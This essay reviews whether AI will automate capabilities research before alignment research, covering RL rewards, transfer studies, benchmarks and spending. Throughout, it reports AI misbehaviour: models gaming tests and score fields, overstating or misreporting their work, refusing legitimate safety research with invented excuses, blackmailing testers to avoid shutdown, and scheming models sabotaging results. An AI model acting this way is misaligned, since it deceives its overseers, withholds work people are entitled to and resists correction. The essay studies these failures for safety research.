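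Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate, or any existing method that divides a task into easier parts, can handle an overall safety assessment. One part might be deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next large one, and experts would disagree about that too. The division still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. The harder problem is combining those judgments. A debate usually breaks a claim into steps of a logical argument, so one false step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain results that may all depend on the same assumption. A critic could point out in far fewer than 150 words that ten papers rely on one theory, but the judge would still have to decide how likely the theory is to be false.

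### Honesty tests as a training proxy

If people can't judge a task well enough to train a model on it, developers can train the model on a related task and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues call the original task the true task and the related one the training proxy. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, and a program can score these predictions. The two tasks seem closely related, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models lie.

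They object that such a proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it. Suppose 100 models take an honesty test. Ninety are honest, and ten lie in ordinary use but recognise the test and tell the truth during it, so all 100 pass. An agent that predicts 100 passes gets a perfect reward, although it has learned nothing about the ten that lie. Training on more results from the same test wouldn't help, because models that lie in ordinary use could still recognise the test and pass it.

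Developers could discover this only by checking the agent's work on the true task, which they couldn't do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a skill will transfer, or they could develop scalable oversight good enough to check the true task. In the second case, they could also train on the true task directly, though training on the proxy might still take fewer resources.

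Researchers can at least study transfer on problems where the answer exists but the supervisor doesn't have it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supply the rewards on tasks that only experts can judge. Experts would then check whether the model had learned the real skill or only how to impress its supervisors. Another suggestion is to give agents the early notes from a research project that finished too recently for the model to know about. The agents could continue the project, and people could compare their results with what the original researchers found.

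A more optimistic argument is that some tasks beyond human ability still have objective answers. Predicting research results is one, since the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance. Developers could build environments from several such tasks, look for training methods that work on all of them, and test those methods on held-out tasks. If a method kept working on new kinds of task, there would be some reason to trust it on tasks with no objective answer. More environments for ordinary coding wouldn't test this, so developers would have to build environments for the purpose.

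This reply is strongest when the model has a skill and training only has to bring it out. It is weaker against the objection about honesty tests, because somebody can eventually check the answers to all the held-out tasks, and a model that behaves well only when somebody can check would pass them all. Leike argued that learning to bring out a model's skills would help considerably with this second problem. If developers can get a model to use its full ability to detect bad behaviour, a similar model should find it hard to hide any. He acknowledged that a model might behave well on most tasks and wait for a rare opportunity to misbehave, but thought it would still have to spend some effort on each task checking for that opportunity.

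### What models learn from a flawed reward

All the rewards in these experiments had flaws, so it matters what models learn from a flawed reward besides how to raise their score. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training language models with RL in four small environments, each with a deliberate loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Some behaved safely only in situations that resembled a test. Others overstated their confidence in their answers, copied text to raise an automatic score, or changed a score field that had been left open to them.

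The loopholes resemble weaknesses in the rewards for research. If a model's report on its own correctness affects its reward, the model has an incentive to exaggerate. Copying text to score well on an automatic metric is similar to padding a research plan to satisfy a rubric.

In some cases, the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while they learned the trick, so a developer who watched only the usual scores would have noticed nothing. Some tricks carried over to other tasks to a limited extent. They also spread to other models trained to imitate the first one's answers. This could affect Wen, Qiu and colleagues' plan to train later research agents on the records of earlier ones, if those records include undetected cheating. In several cases, a trick was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through RL than from one that had learned it by imitation, so correcting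 a faulty reward may not be enough to fix a model that has already trained on it.

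## What released models and spending on environments show

Flawed rewards changed the models in those small experiments, so they may have changed the models that companies sell in similar ways. The largest companies train models on far more environments than any published experiment has used, but they reveal little about them. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies pay for and what their models do well.

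### What AI companies buy

Barber and Denain's interviewees described a market that began with mathematics and coding. Demand for mathematics tasks may now be shrinking, because they are easy to produce but the skill carries over less well to other work. The main growth is in office work, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer record, often inside a copy of a commercial program like Slack or Excel. One founder expected this category to grow very fast because AI companies look for work that is valuable and quantifiable.

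Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complicated software-engineering task occasionally costs $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of Slack can cost $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, so training on a faulty task can waste more money on compute than the task's price.

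Research tasks are expensive by these standards, both to run and to build. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, prices an hour on an H100 GPU at $2.50. At that rate, one batch of 128 proposals in Si and colleagues' pre-training environment costs about $1,070, so $2,400 would pay for just over two of the 68 batches they ran. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours building each of their tasks, which comes to about $3,600 at the $119 an hour they use for experts' time.

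In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. That would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each, but it is small next to OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026, which was about $19 billion. The $1 billion was for environments in general, so we can't tell from it how much Anthropic meant to spend on AI research tasks.

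Purchases probably understate the number of those tasks. Barber and Denain found that AI companies increasingly build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they already employ experts in fields such as AI research. The environments that matter most for comparing capabilities research with alignment research are therefore among the least likely to be sold on the market.

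A few are public. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments that include the nanoGPT speedrun. The startup Inherent used RL to train an agent called Faraday, built on a model with 27 billion weights, to replicate research papers. Faraday did this better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story. This is weak evidence, but replication is a promising source of tasks for both fields because the original paper provides a result to compare against.

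Quality is hard to maintain even for ordinary tasks. Models have cheated by searching for a published solution, or by reading later versions of a code repository that already contained the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a task robust against reward hacking. Companies can fairly easily find experts to write tasks, but struggle to supervise them and to make sure they don't use a language model to write the tasks. Code can also pass a repository's tests and still be badly designed, so the reward is incomplete even in software engineering.

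A company without a good reward can still train a model on good examples. One interviewee said that imitation is more practical than RL when people can easily produce good work but can't reliably grade it. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore train a model on excellent alignment research without building an environment for it, and nobody would see this in the market for environments.

The purchases are equally consistent with companies training first on whatever is easy to reward or on whatever their customers will pay for. Office work and writing faster kernels are both easy to reward, and customers will pay for both.

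### Less effort where checking is hard

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that models behave worst on work that is hard to check. In his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mainly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

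For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. The model skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report. It tended to skip the parts where it was most likely to fail visibly. If he asked whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

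A second copy of the model could catch many of these problems, but not reliably. Reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, in a few cases even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the runs that cheated looked better while accomplishing less. This is a bad sign for environments that use an AI judge to reward research.

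He describes a separate problem with conceptual work and writing, where the models seem barely to try. He thought overselling hurt safety research only modestly more than capabilities research at the time, while the lack of effort on conceptual work was clearly worse for safety.

His main guess at the cause is that training rewarded work for looking good when graders couldn't tell whether it was good. Some of the behaviour has other possible explanations. For example, Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) ran out, so it may have learned to avoid being cut off. For many of his examples, he couldn't tell how much of the problem was unwillingness and how much was inability.

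Many people, especially employees of AI companies, disagree with Greenblatt and believe that current models genuinely try to do what they are supposed to. Part of the disagreement may come from how people use the models. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for a long time on very hard problems, and he expects someone who works closely with a model on ordinary code to see far less of this behavior. People had also told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks. His account has no error rates or controlled comparison, so it describes the pattern better than it measures its size.

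The pattern may also be changing quickly. Opus 4.6 was already better than Opus 4.5, and Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it.

Later tests suggest that some of it has persisted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. But testers also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic now tests specifically for lazy investigation and uncritical reporting of flawed results, both close to what Greenblatt complained about.

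### A test of choosing experiments

Current models look much stronger in TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn designed to measure the part of research skill that involves choosing experiments and learning from the results. Each of its eight tasks poses a fixed research problem. The model under test, called the Researcher, has 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU, which it must use within 120 hours. It describes each experiment to a Coder, which writes and runs the program and reports the score on a validation set. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results should come from the choice of experiments rather than programming ability. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees.

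Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. They used the same Coder and budget, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is how much compute a Researcher saves. If a model takes 20 GPU-hours to first reach the score that the best expert finishes with after 40, its multiplier is 2. If the expert does better, the roles are swapped and the multiplier is below 1. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching the expert's final score after about 17 GPU-hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from the expert comparison barely changed the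 result.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach an expert's result seems to be improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

The models still lack some good habits. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality. Most submissions from the more efficient runs combined known techniques, and none contained a technique that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not require one.

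The topics include choosing pre-training data, pre-training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences, and aligning models against adversarial prompts. The last resembles jailbreak defence, so TasteVal includes some alignment research, but only alignment research that can be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made every task easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random error. The benchmark therefore mostly resembles tuning a training run and has little in common with judging whether a model is safe to release.

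Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models on "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher received no validation scores and knew that someone would score its submission but not how. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 5 often chose public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

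This comparison is unusually useful because it changes how measurable the work is while keeping the research problem the same. With only four tasks, though, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert attempted the messy versions, so human performance might drop just as much without a score. The models also weren't trained during the test, so it doesn't show whether training on scored tasks makes a model worse at unscored ones.

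### A test of judging safety proposals

Models look less capable on a benchmark of alignment research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

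Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost every model was within two standard deviations of chance. Opus 5 was near chance, although it was about as efficient as the best experts on the four ordinary TasteVal tasks.

| | *TasteVal* | *TASTE* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI research with measured results | AI safety research proposals |
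| What the model does | Proposes experiments and learns from each result | Picks the better of two proposals |
| What decides the score | Results on hidden test data | Researchers' preferences |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.12 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, on four tasks | Near chance |
| Best model tested | Claude Opus 5.5: 2.3 times as efficient | Claude Fable 5: 60% |

The two tests differ in too many ways besides their subject for the table to prove that models have learned capabilities research but not alignment research. In *TasteVal*, a model can recover from a bad first idea because it sees the result, whereas *TASTE* requires it to judge an idea that nobody has tried. A model might do equally badly at choosing between two untested proposals for improving a training run. *TASTE* also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model that spots a flaw they all missed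 loses a point.

Some of the gap may also come from how little work the models did. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, objected that Fable used very few tokens and couldn't search the web, and doubted that either had enough time to form a considered opinion. In *TasteVal*, by contrast, models could think for as long as they liked within the 120 hours.

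### What the companies' tests cover

Companies write the AI research sections of their system cards mainly to check whether a model could dangerously accelerate AI development. The first AI research suite in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has six tasks, none of which is alignment research: kernels, time series forecasting, text-based RL, language model training, RL for a four-legged robot, and a new compiler. Models have a longer record of success in capabilities research partly because developers have tested them on it more.

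Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is still far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. That conclusion doesn't distinguish between alignment and capabilities staff.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a gap in Claude Mythos 5's performance between well-defined and open-ended work. When tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect choosing what to measure to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, but METR's evidence of this weakness comes from only one task.

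In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The main evidence was its performance on a limited-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun and information from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used that speedrun and a dataset of human-rated conceptual arguments, so evaluators have at least started to test both kinds of work on the same model.

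The largest investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate would be about the same whether Anthropic's models were improving just as fast at work without clear answers or hardly at all.

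### The missing training records

If models are better at capabilities research than at alignment research, easier rewards could be one explanation. Another is that models have probably read far more about making neural networks work than about making them safe. Companies may also have put less effort into teaching alignment research, or alignment research may be harder. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before discussing their views, so people also struggle to judge proposals.

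A model's skill at a measurable task doesn't prove that it was trained on that task either. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that AI companies may not yet be training models to choose experiments well. The rapid progress on their benchmark could come from models becoming more capable in general.

To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know which tasks a model trained on, how much compute went to each kind of task, and how the rewards worked. In its section on training data for Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but does not break it down by subject.

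Anthropic has better records internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its access, which included metrics on RL and the training compute used in each domain. Those figures could show whether Anthropic spends more on training models for one kind of research than for another. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it means outsiders don't know the training mix.

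Open projects have a similar gap. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published systems that do AI research or related science. Of the 24 that could run, 83% came with code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Developers who train such agents with RL typically release the trained model and its data, but not a version of the reward that others can rerun. People outside the project can then see how well the agent scored on a benchmark, but they cannot check whether the reward used to train it was sound. If they had the reward program, they could test it on deliberately bad answers and see which ones it accepted.

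## Whether trainability decides which research AI learns first

Since the training records are private, nobody outside the AI companies can check directly whether easier rewards have made models better at capabilities research. It is still possible to split the claim into steps and look for evidence on each:

1. Capabilities research is easier to turn into RL environments than alignment research.
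2. AI companies therefore do more RL on capabilities tasks.
3. That training improves models more at capabilities research than at alignment research.
4. AI therefore automates capabilities research first.

Step 1 is clearly true at the extremes. Companies can reward a model for writing a faster kernel, but nobody knows how to reward one for an overall safety assessment. Between these extremes, capabilities and alignment tasks often differ little in how easily a model can be trained on them. For example, testing a proposal for one of the ten alignment failures that Chen and colleagues studied took less GPU time than testing a proposal in Si and colleagues' nanoGPT environment. So the claim mostly concerns alignment research that has no usable score, and whether it holds depends on how much a model learns about that research by training on everything else.

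### Amodei's case for transfer

If RL on coding and mathematics teaches general research skill, it matters much less which kinds of research have rewards of their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended a view of this kind in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He compared RL with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and picked up abilities that nobody had aimed for, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

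Amodei thinks RL is going the same way. It started with competition mathematics, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. He said that Anthropic builds environments to get this kind of generalisation, not to cover every skill, and that it already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. His remaining doubt was that models might master everything checkable and generalise to a lot of other work, but still fall short on work such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

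Bowkis and colleagues cite this interview but disagree with it. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on human ratings of similar writing or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. This direct training may explain the skill better than transfer from mathematics does. Such training wouldn't work for tasks that people consistently misjudge.

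Their reply removes one piece of evidence for transfer but does not show that transfer fails. Settling the question requires training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

### Transfer in controlled experiments

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics and conversation in *Where and What to Reward?*. They used RL to train copies of an open model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences. They tested the models on mathematics (MATH500), coding (HumanEval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers).

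| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic reward | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with an automatic reward produced 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard. That is a lot of transfer, but more mathematics-style training may not close the gap. Another model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored about the same as the mathematics-trained model (30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard).

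Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The copy trained only on chat never saw a correct answer to a mathematics problem, yet it improved at mathematics and coding almost as much as the copy trained on mathematics. If research skills transferred in the same way, a model could learn much from tasks without automatic rewards, provided the learned reward was sound.

This is limited evidence. The untrained model was very bad at following requests, so almost any RL may have helped it. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and coding, which suggests that training mainly brought out skills the model already had. Ordinary chat is also the kind of fuzzy task that people judge well.

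Transfer also depends on which tasks a model trains on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a trained model's guaranteed minimum accuracy outside its training domain. Training on mathematics raised this minimum for coding, database queries and general reasoning, but training on database queries lowered it for mathematics.

### More environments and diminishing returns

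Amodei's argument is about breadth, which Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested more directly in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 small environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each environment generates its own problems and raises the difficulty once the model solves 90% of the problems at the current level, so few rollouts are wasted on problems that are far too easy or too hard.

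The starting model had 1.5 billion weights, had already been through over 20,000 GPU-hours of RL, and had nearly stopped improving. Training it on the 400 environments raised its average on six outside tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the compute. In a separate experiment, adding training environments steadily improved performance on 50 others kept out of training.

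So variety helps, as Amodei predicted, but all of those tests have checkable answers. The experiment shows transfer among such tasks and didn't test transfer to research that people can't judge.

In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a limit in work closer to what companies buy. They built 5,465 environments from reusable parts, with tasks such as paying only approved invoices. They used 1,516 of these to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly strong open model, with RL, and tested it on 600 business tasks in applications that never appeared in training.

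The model's pass rate on the test started at 37.6%. By step 40 it was between 38.3% and 41.3%, and it stayed in that range while the reward on the training tasks kept rising. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model kept fitting its training environments after it had learned whatever would transfer. Even the early gain is uncertain, because almost none of the comparisons with the untrained model were statistically significant.

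This is one training run, and the model that wrote its checkers was weaker than the one being trained. Better environments might have raised the plateau. But a company watching only the training reward would have thought its model was still improving at office work in general. On research tasks with no held-out score, it would have no way to notice such a plateau.

Jiang and colleagues also trained two weaker models to imitate successful attempts at these tasks. This raised one model's pass rate from 16.0% to 32.0%, but both models became five to eight points worse at recognising when they should not use a tool at all. Every training task had required some action, so the models had not been taught to decline. Similarly, a model trained only in research environments where there is an improvement to find may become worse at reporting when there is none.

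### Code and experiments in both fields

Alignment researchers and capabilities researchers both write code, launch training runs and read logs, so a model that learns these skills from capabilities tasks can use them for either kind of research. This may explain why Claude models did so well on weak-to-strong supervision and on Chen and colleagues' ten failures. Anthropic could also have trained them on similar tasks, but ordinary coding skill would account for much of the result.

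Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that during 2025 Claude went from writing little of his colleagues' research code to writing almost all of it, and also took over most of the reading of transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike thinks automated engineering will make alignment researchers far more productive even if models never acquire good research taste, because decisions that need taste take very little of the researchers' time.

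The overall speedup depends on how much of a project's time goes to code and experiments. Suppose they take 80% of the time, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%, of its former time, a speedup of 3.6. If code and experiments take 95%, the speedup is 6.9. These shares of time may understate the importance of taste, since one bad choice of experiment can waste all the work that follows.

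Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the parts can be separated so neatly. Automated red teaming, in which agents try to provoke bad behaviour, looks like engineering, but somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, what a transcript means and how to present the results. A commenter on Leike's post made the same point about code, saying that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of such decisions, too many for people to check them all. Leike replied that most of them probably don't matter much, though he agreed that improving models on fuzzy tasks was one of the weakest points of the plan.

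How much alignment research a model does depends on its willingness as well as its skill. Greenblatt has heard of cases in which Claude refused to help with safety research and invented a poor excuse, apparently because it disliked the project. It often refuses to train another model to be helpful without restrictions, which is a normal request from a safety team. A model like that could be good at alignment research and still do less of it than capabilities research, even if both were equally easy to reward.

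### Building what pays

Companies might do more RL on capabilities tasks simply because faster training and better products are worth more to them. Tasks that are easy to train on are usually also profitable, so separating the two explanations requires cases where ease and profit differ. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to grade, yet demand for mathematics tasks may be falling. Companies pay heavily for copies of office software, even though the tasks are harder to build and check. Both cases suggest that being easy to grade isn't enough for a task to attract spending.

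Investment can also make a task easier to reward. Kernel environments became usable after researchers spent a long time finding and closing loopholes. A company that cared as much about measuring sabotage could presumably make progress on that too, but investment wouldn't give it a safe way to observe a catastrophic failure.

Companies pay for alignment work when it affects their products. Leike writes that earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made examples for the model to imitate, RL prompts and data for its reward models, and the behaviour almost disappeared from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This trained the model to behave well, not to do alignment research, but it shows that a lack of interest from companies is a different problem from the lack of a reward to train on. More money would help if companies lacked interest, but it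 might do little to supply a missing reward.

### Whether AI research is verifiable enough

The claim also assumes that RL can produce a good capabilities researcher. Patel pressed Greenblatt on this in another interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). Greenblatt called AI research "pretty verifiable". A company can give a model eight GPUs and have it train a small language model, an image classifier or a video generator, then reward it based on the result. He presumes companies already do some RL on tasks like these and could create many more such tasks.

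He thinks machine learning suits RL better than mathematics does in some ways. A mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished, but someone trying to halve the time a training run takes can see when they are halfway there. Improvements also tend to compound. If twenty changes each cut the compute for a training run by 5%, and none interferes with the others, the run needs 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the original amount.

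Patel objected that some of the most valuable advances don't come from trying to lower a number. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, eventually improved training, but someone first had to think of looking for them and work out how. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. This only partly answers the objection, because an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to come up with. Greenblatt expects models to struggle more with practical intuition, such as which settings to use and which experiments are worth running.

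For Greenblatt, the least verifiable part of AI research is making decisions about the largest experiments, which a company can run only a few times. He suggested several ways around this:

- Companies can train somewhat smaller models and so get more attempts. He thinks they already do, which would help explain why the price per token of top models hasn't risen much since GPT-4.
- They can plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward a model for finding it, since bugs have ruined some large runs.
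- They can wait to see which of a model's real experiments worked out, then turn those into new environments.

The last suggestion would help capabilities research more than alignment research, because a company may not find out in time whether a safety argument about a much more capable model was correct.

Greenblatt expects transfer from these small tasks to the rest of AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He also finds it hard to name any kind of thinking, even the kinds that are hard to check, at which models haven't improved a lot since GPT-4. That fits Amodei's view, but the newer models also had more pretraining and more human feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL on checkable tasks.

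### Automating the measurable parts of alignment first

Alignment research can be automated one area at a time. Leike lists several areas that already have a measure of progress: performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong supervision, automated audits for the behaviour of released models, and automated attacks for AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. For areas without such a measure, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise it, seeing how they cheat, and revising it until it is hard to exploit.

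Carlsmith expects the measurable work to help with conceptual research, because many of the open questions about conceptual research are experimental. Researchers could insert mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could have models forecast the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation. They could train models on easy problems and measure how well the skill carries over to harder ones. If automating conceptual research mostly requires experiments like these, AI could start on them before it is any good at conceptual research.

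Leike adds that the goal is only a model that people can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research. People could still read and understand its work, and it could then try to align systems much smarter than itself.

The plan's supporters acknowledge gaps in it. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers, so methods that help a model or a judge reason had nothing to improve. Carlsmith assumes that the models in his experiments aren't deliberately distorting the results, but a scheming model would.

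Leike suggests making up for models' poor research taste by letting them try many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. Repetition guards well against luck but does little about an assumption that every copy of the experiment shares, which is the sort of error that most worries Bowkis and colleagues. They also think people are bad at supervising decisions about which research directions deserve resources. An automated programme could therefore do excellent work on every measurable question and still neglect the questions that matter.

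### An estimate of the order

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) is the most explicit forecast of which research AI will speed up first. It forecasts the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research progress ten times as fast as they do today. Five are safety areas: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. The five capabilities areas are pre-training methods, post-training methods, data, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and efficiency.

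Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that is easier to speed up. The weighted averages are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. Combining the published scores and weights shows how much each factor adds to the difference of 1.24:

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
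| Needs labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Better feedback is the largest advantage for capabilities research, and without it the gap with alignment research would almost disappear. But the need for compute nearly cancels that advantage. Extra AI researchers can't do much for a field that is short of GPUs, which is why pre-training methods score only 5.37, below interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. Agent scaffolding (7.35) and efficiency (7.09) score highest, and alignment theory (4.04) scores lowest.

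These numbers are rough. The forecast took about a week to make, and its scores combine one person's judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. It treats the weights as very uncertain. "Quality of feedback" also covers more than trainability, since good feedback helps people judge research and helps agents search even if nobody trains on it. The estimate therefore supports the conclusion that capabilities research will probably speed up first, but only partly because of RL.

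One commenter thought that task length should favour safety research. To find out whether a change makes an AI better at week-long tasks, a capabilities researcher has to let it work for a week or find a quicker proxy. Many alignment experiments could still take minutes or hours. Efficiency research would also avoid the long wait, because it makes a model cheaper to run without changing its abilities.

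Even a modest delay in automating alignment research could matter if AI progress speeds up. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, perhaps followed by four or five years' worth of progress within a year. Suppose that capabilities research takes four years to automate, and that models' skill at alignment research grows 80% as fast as their skill at capabilities research. At a steady pace, alignment research would take five years to automate. If progress became four or five times as fast after the fourth year, the remaining year's worth would take three months or less. People would have only those months to prepare, and models would still advance by a full year's worth before they could automate alignment research.

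### Building alignment environments on purpose

If poor feedback holds alignment research back, researchers could try to improve it. The January forecast recommends turning more safety problems into measurable ones. It suggests building models with deliberate flaws to study, and simulations in which one AI attempts sabotage while another tries to stop it. It also recommends publishing failed experiments and detailed research proposals, which would give models more to learn from. Finally, it proposes that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities.

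Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks aimed at the hardest part, combining many uncertain results. In one, agents forecast events that depend on each other. Ten close elections on the same day would be an example, because if the polls are wrong in one, they are probably wrong in the same direction in the others. A program could score the forecasts afterwards, and an agent that treated the elections as independent would do badly over many such sets.

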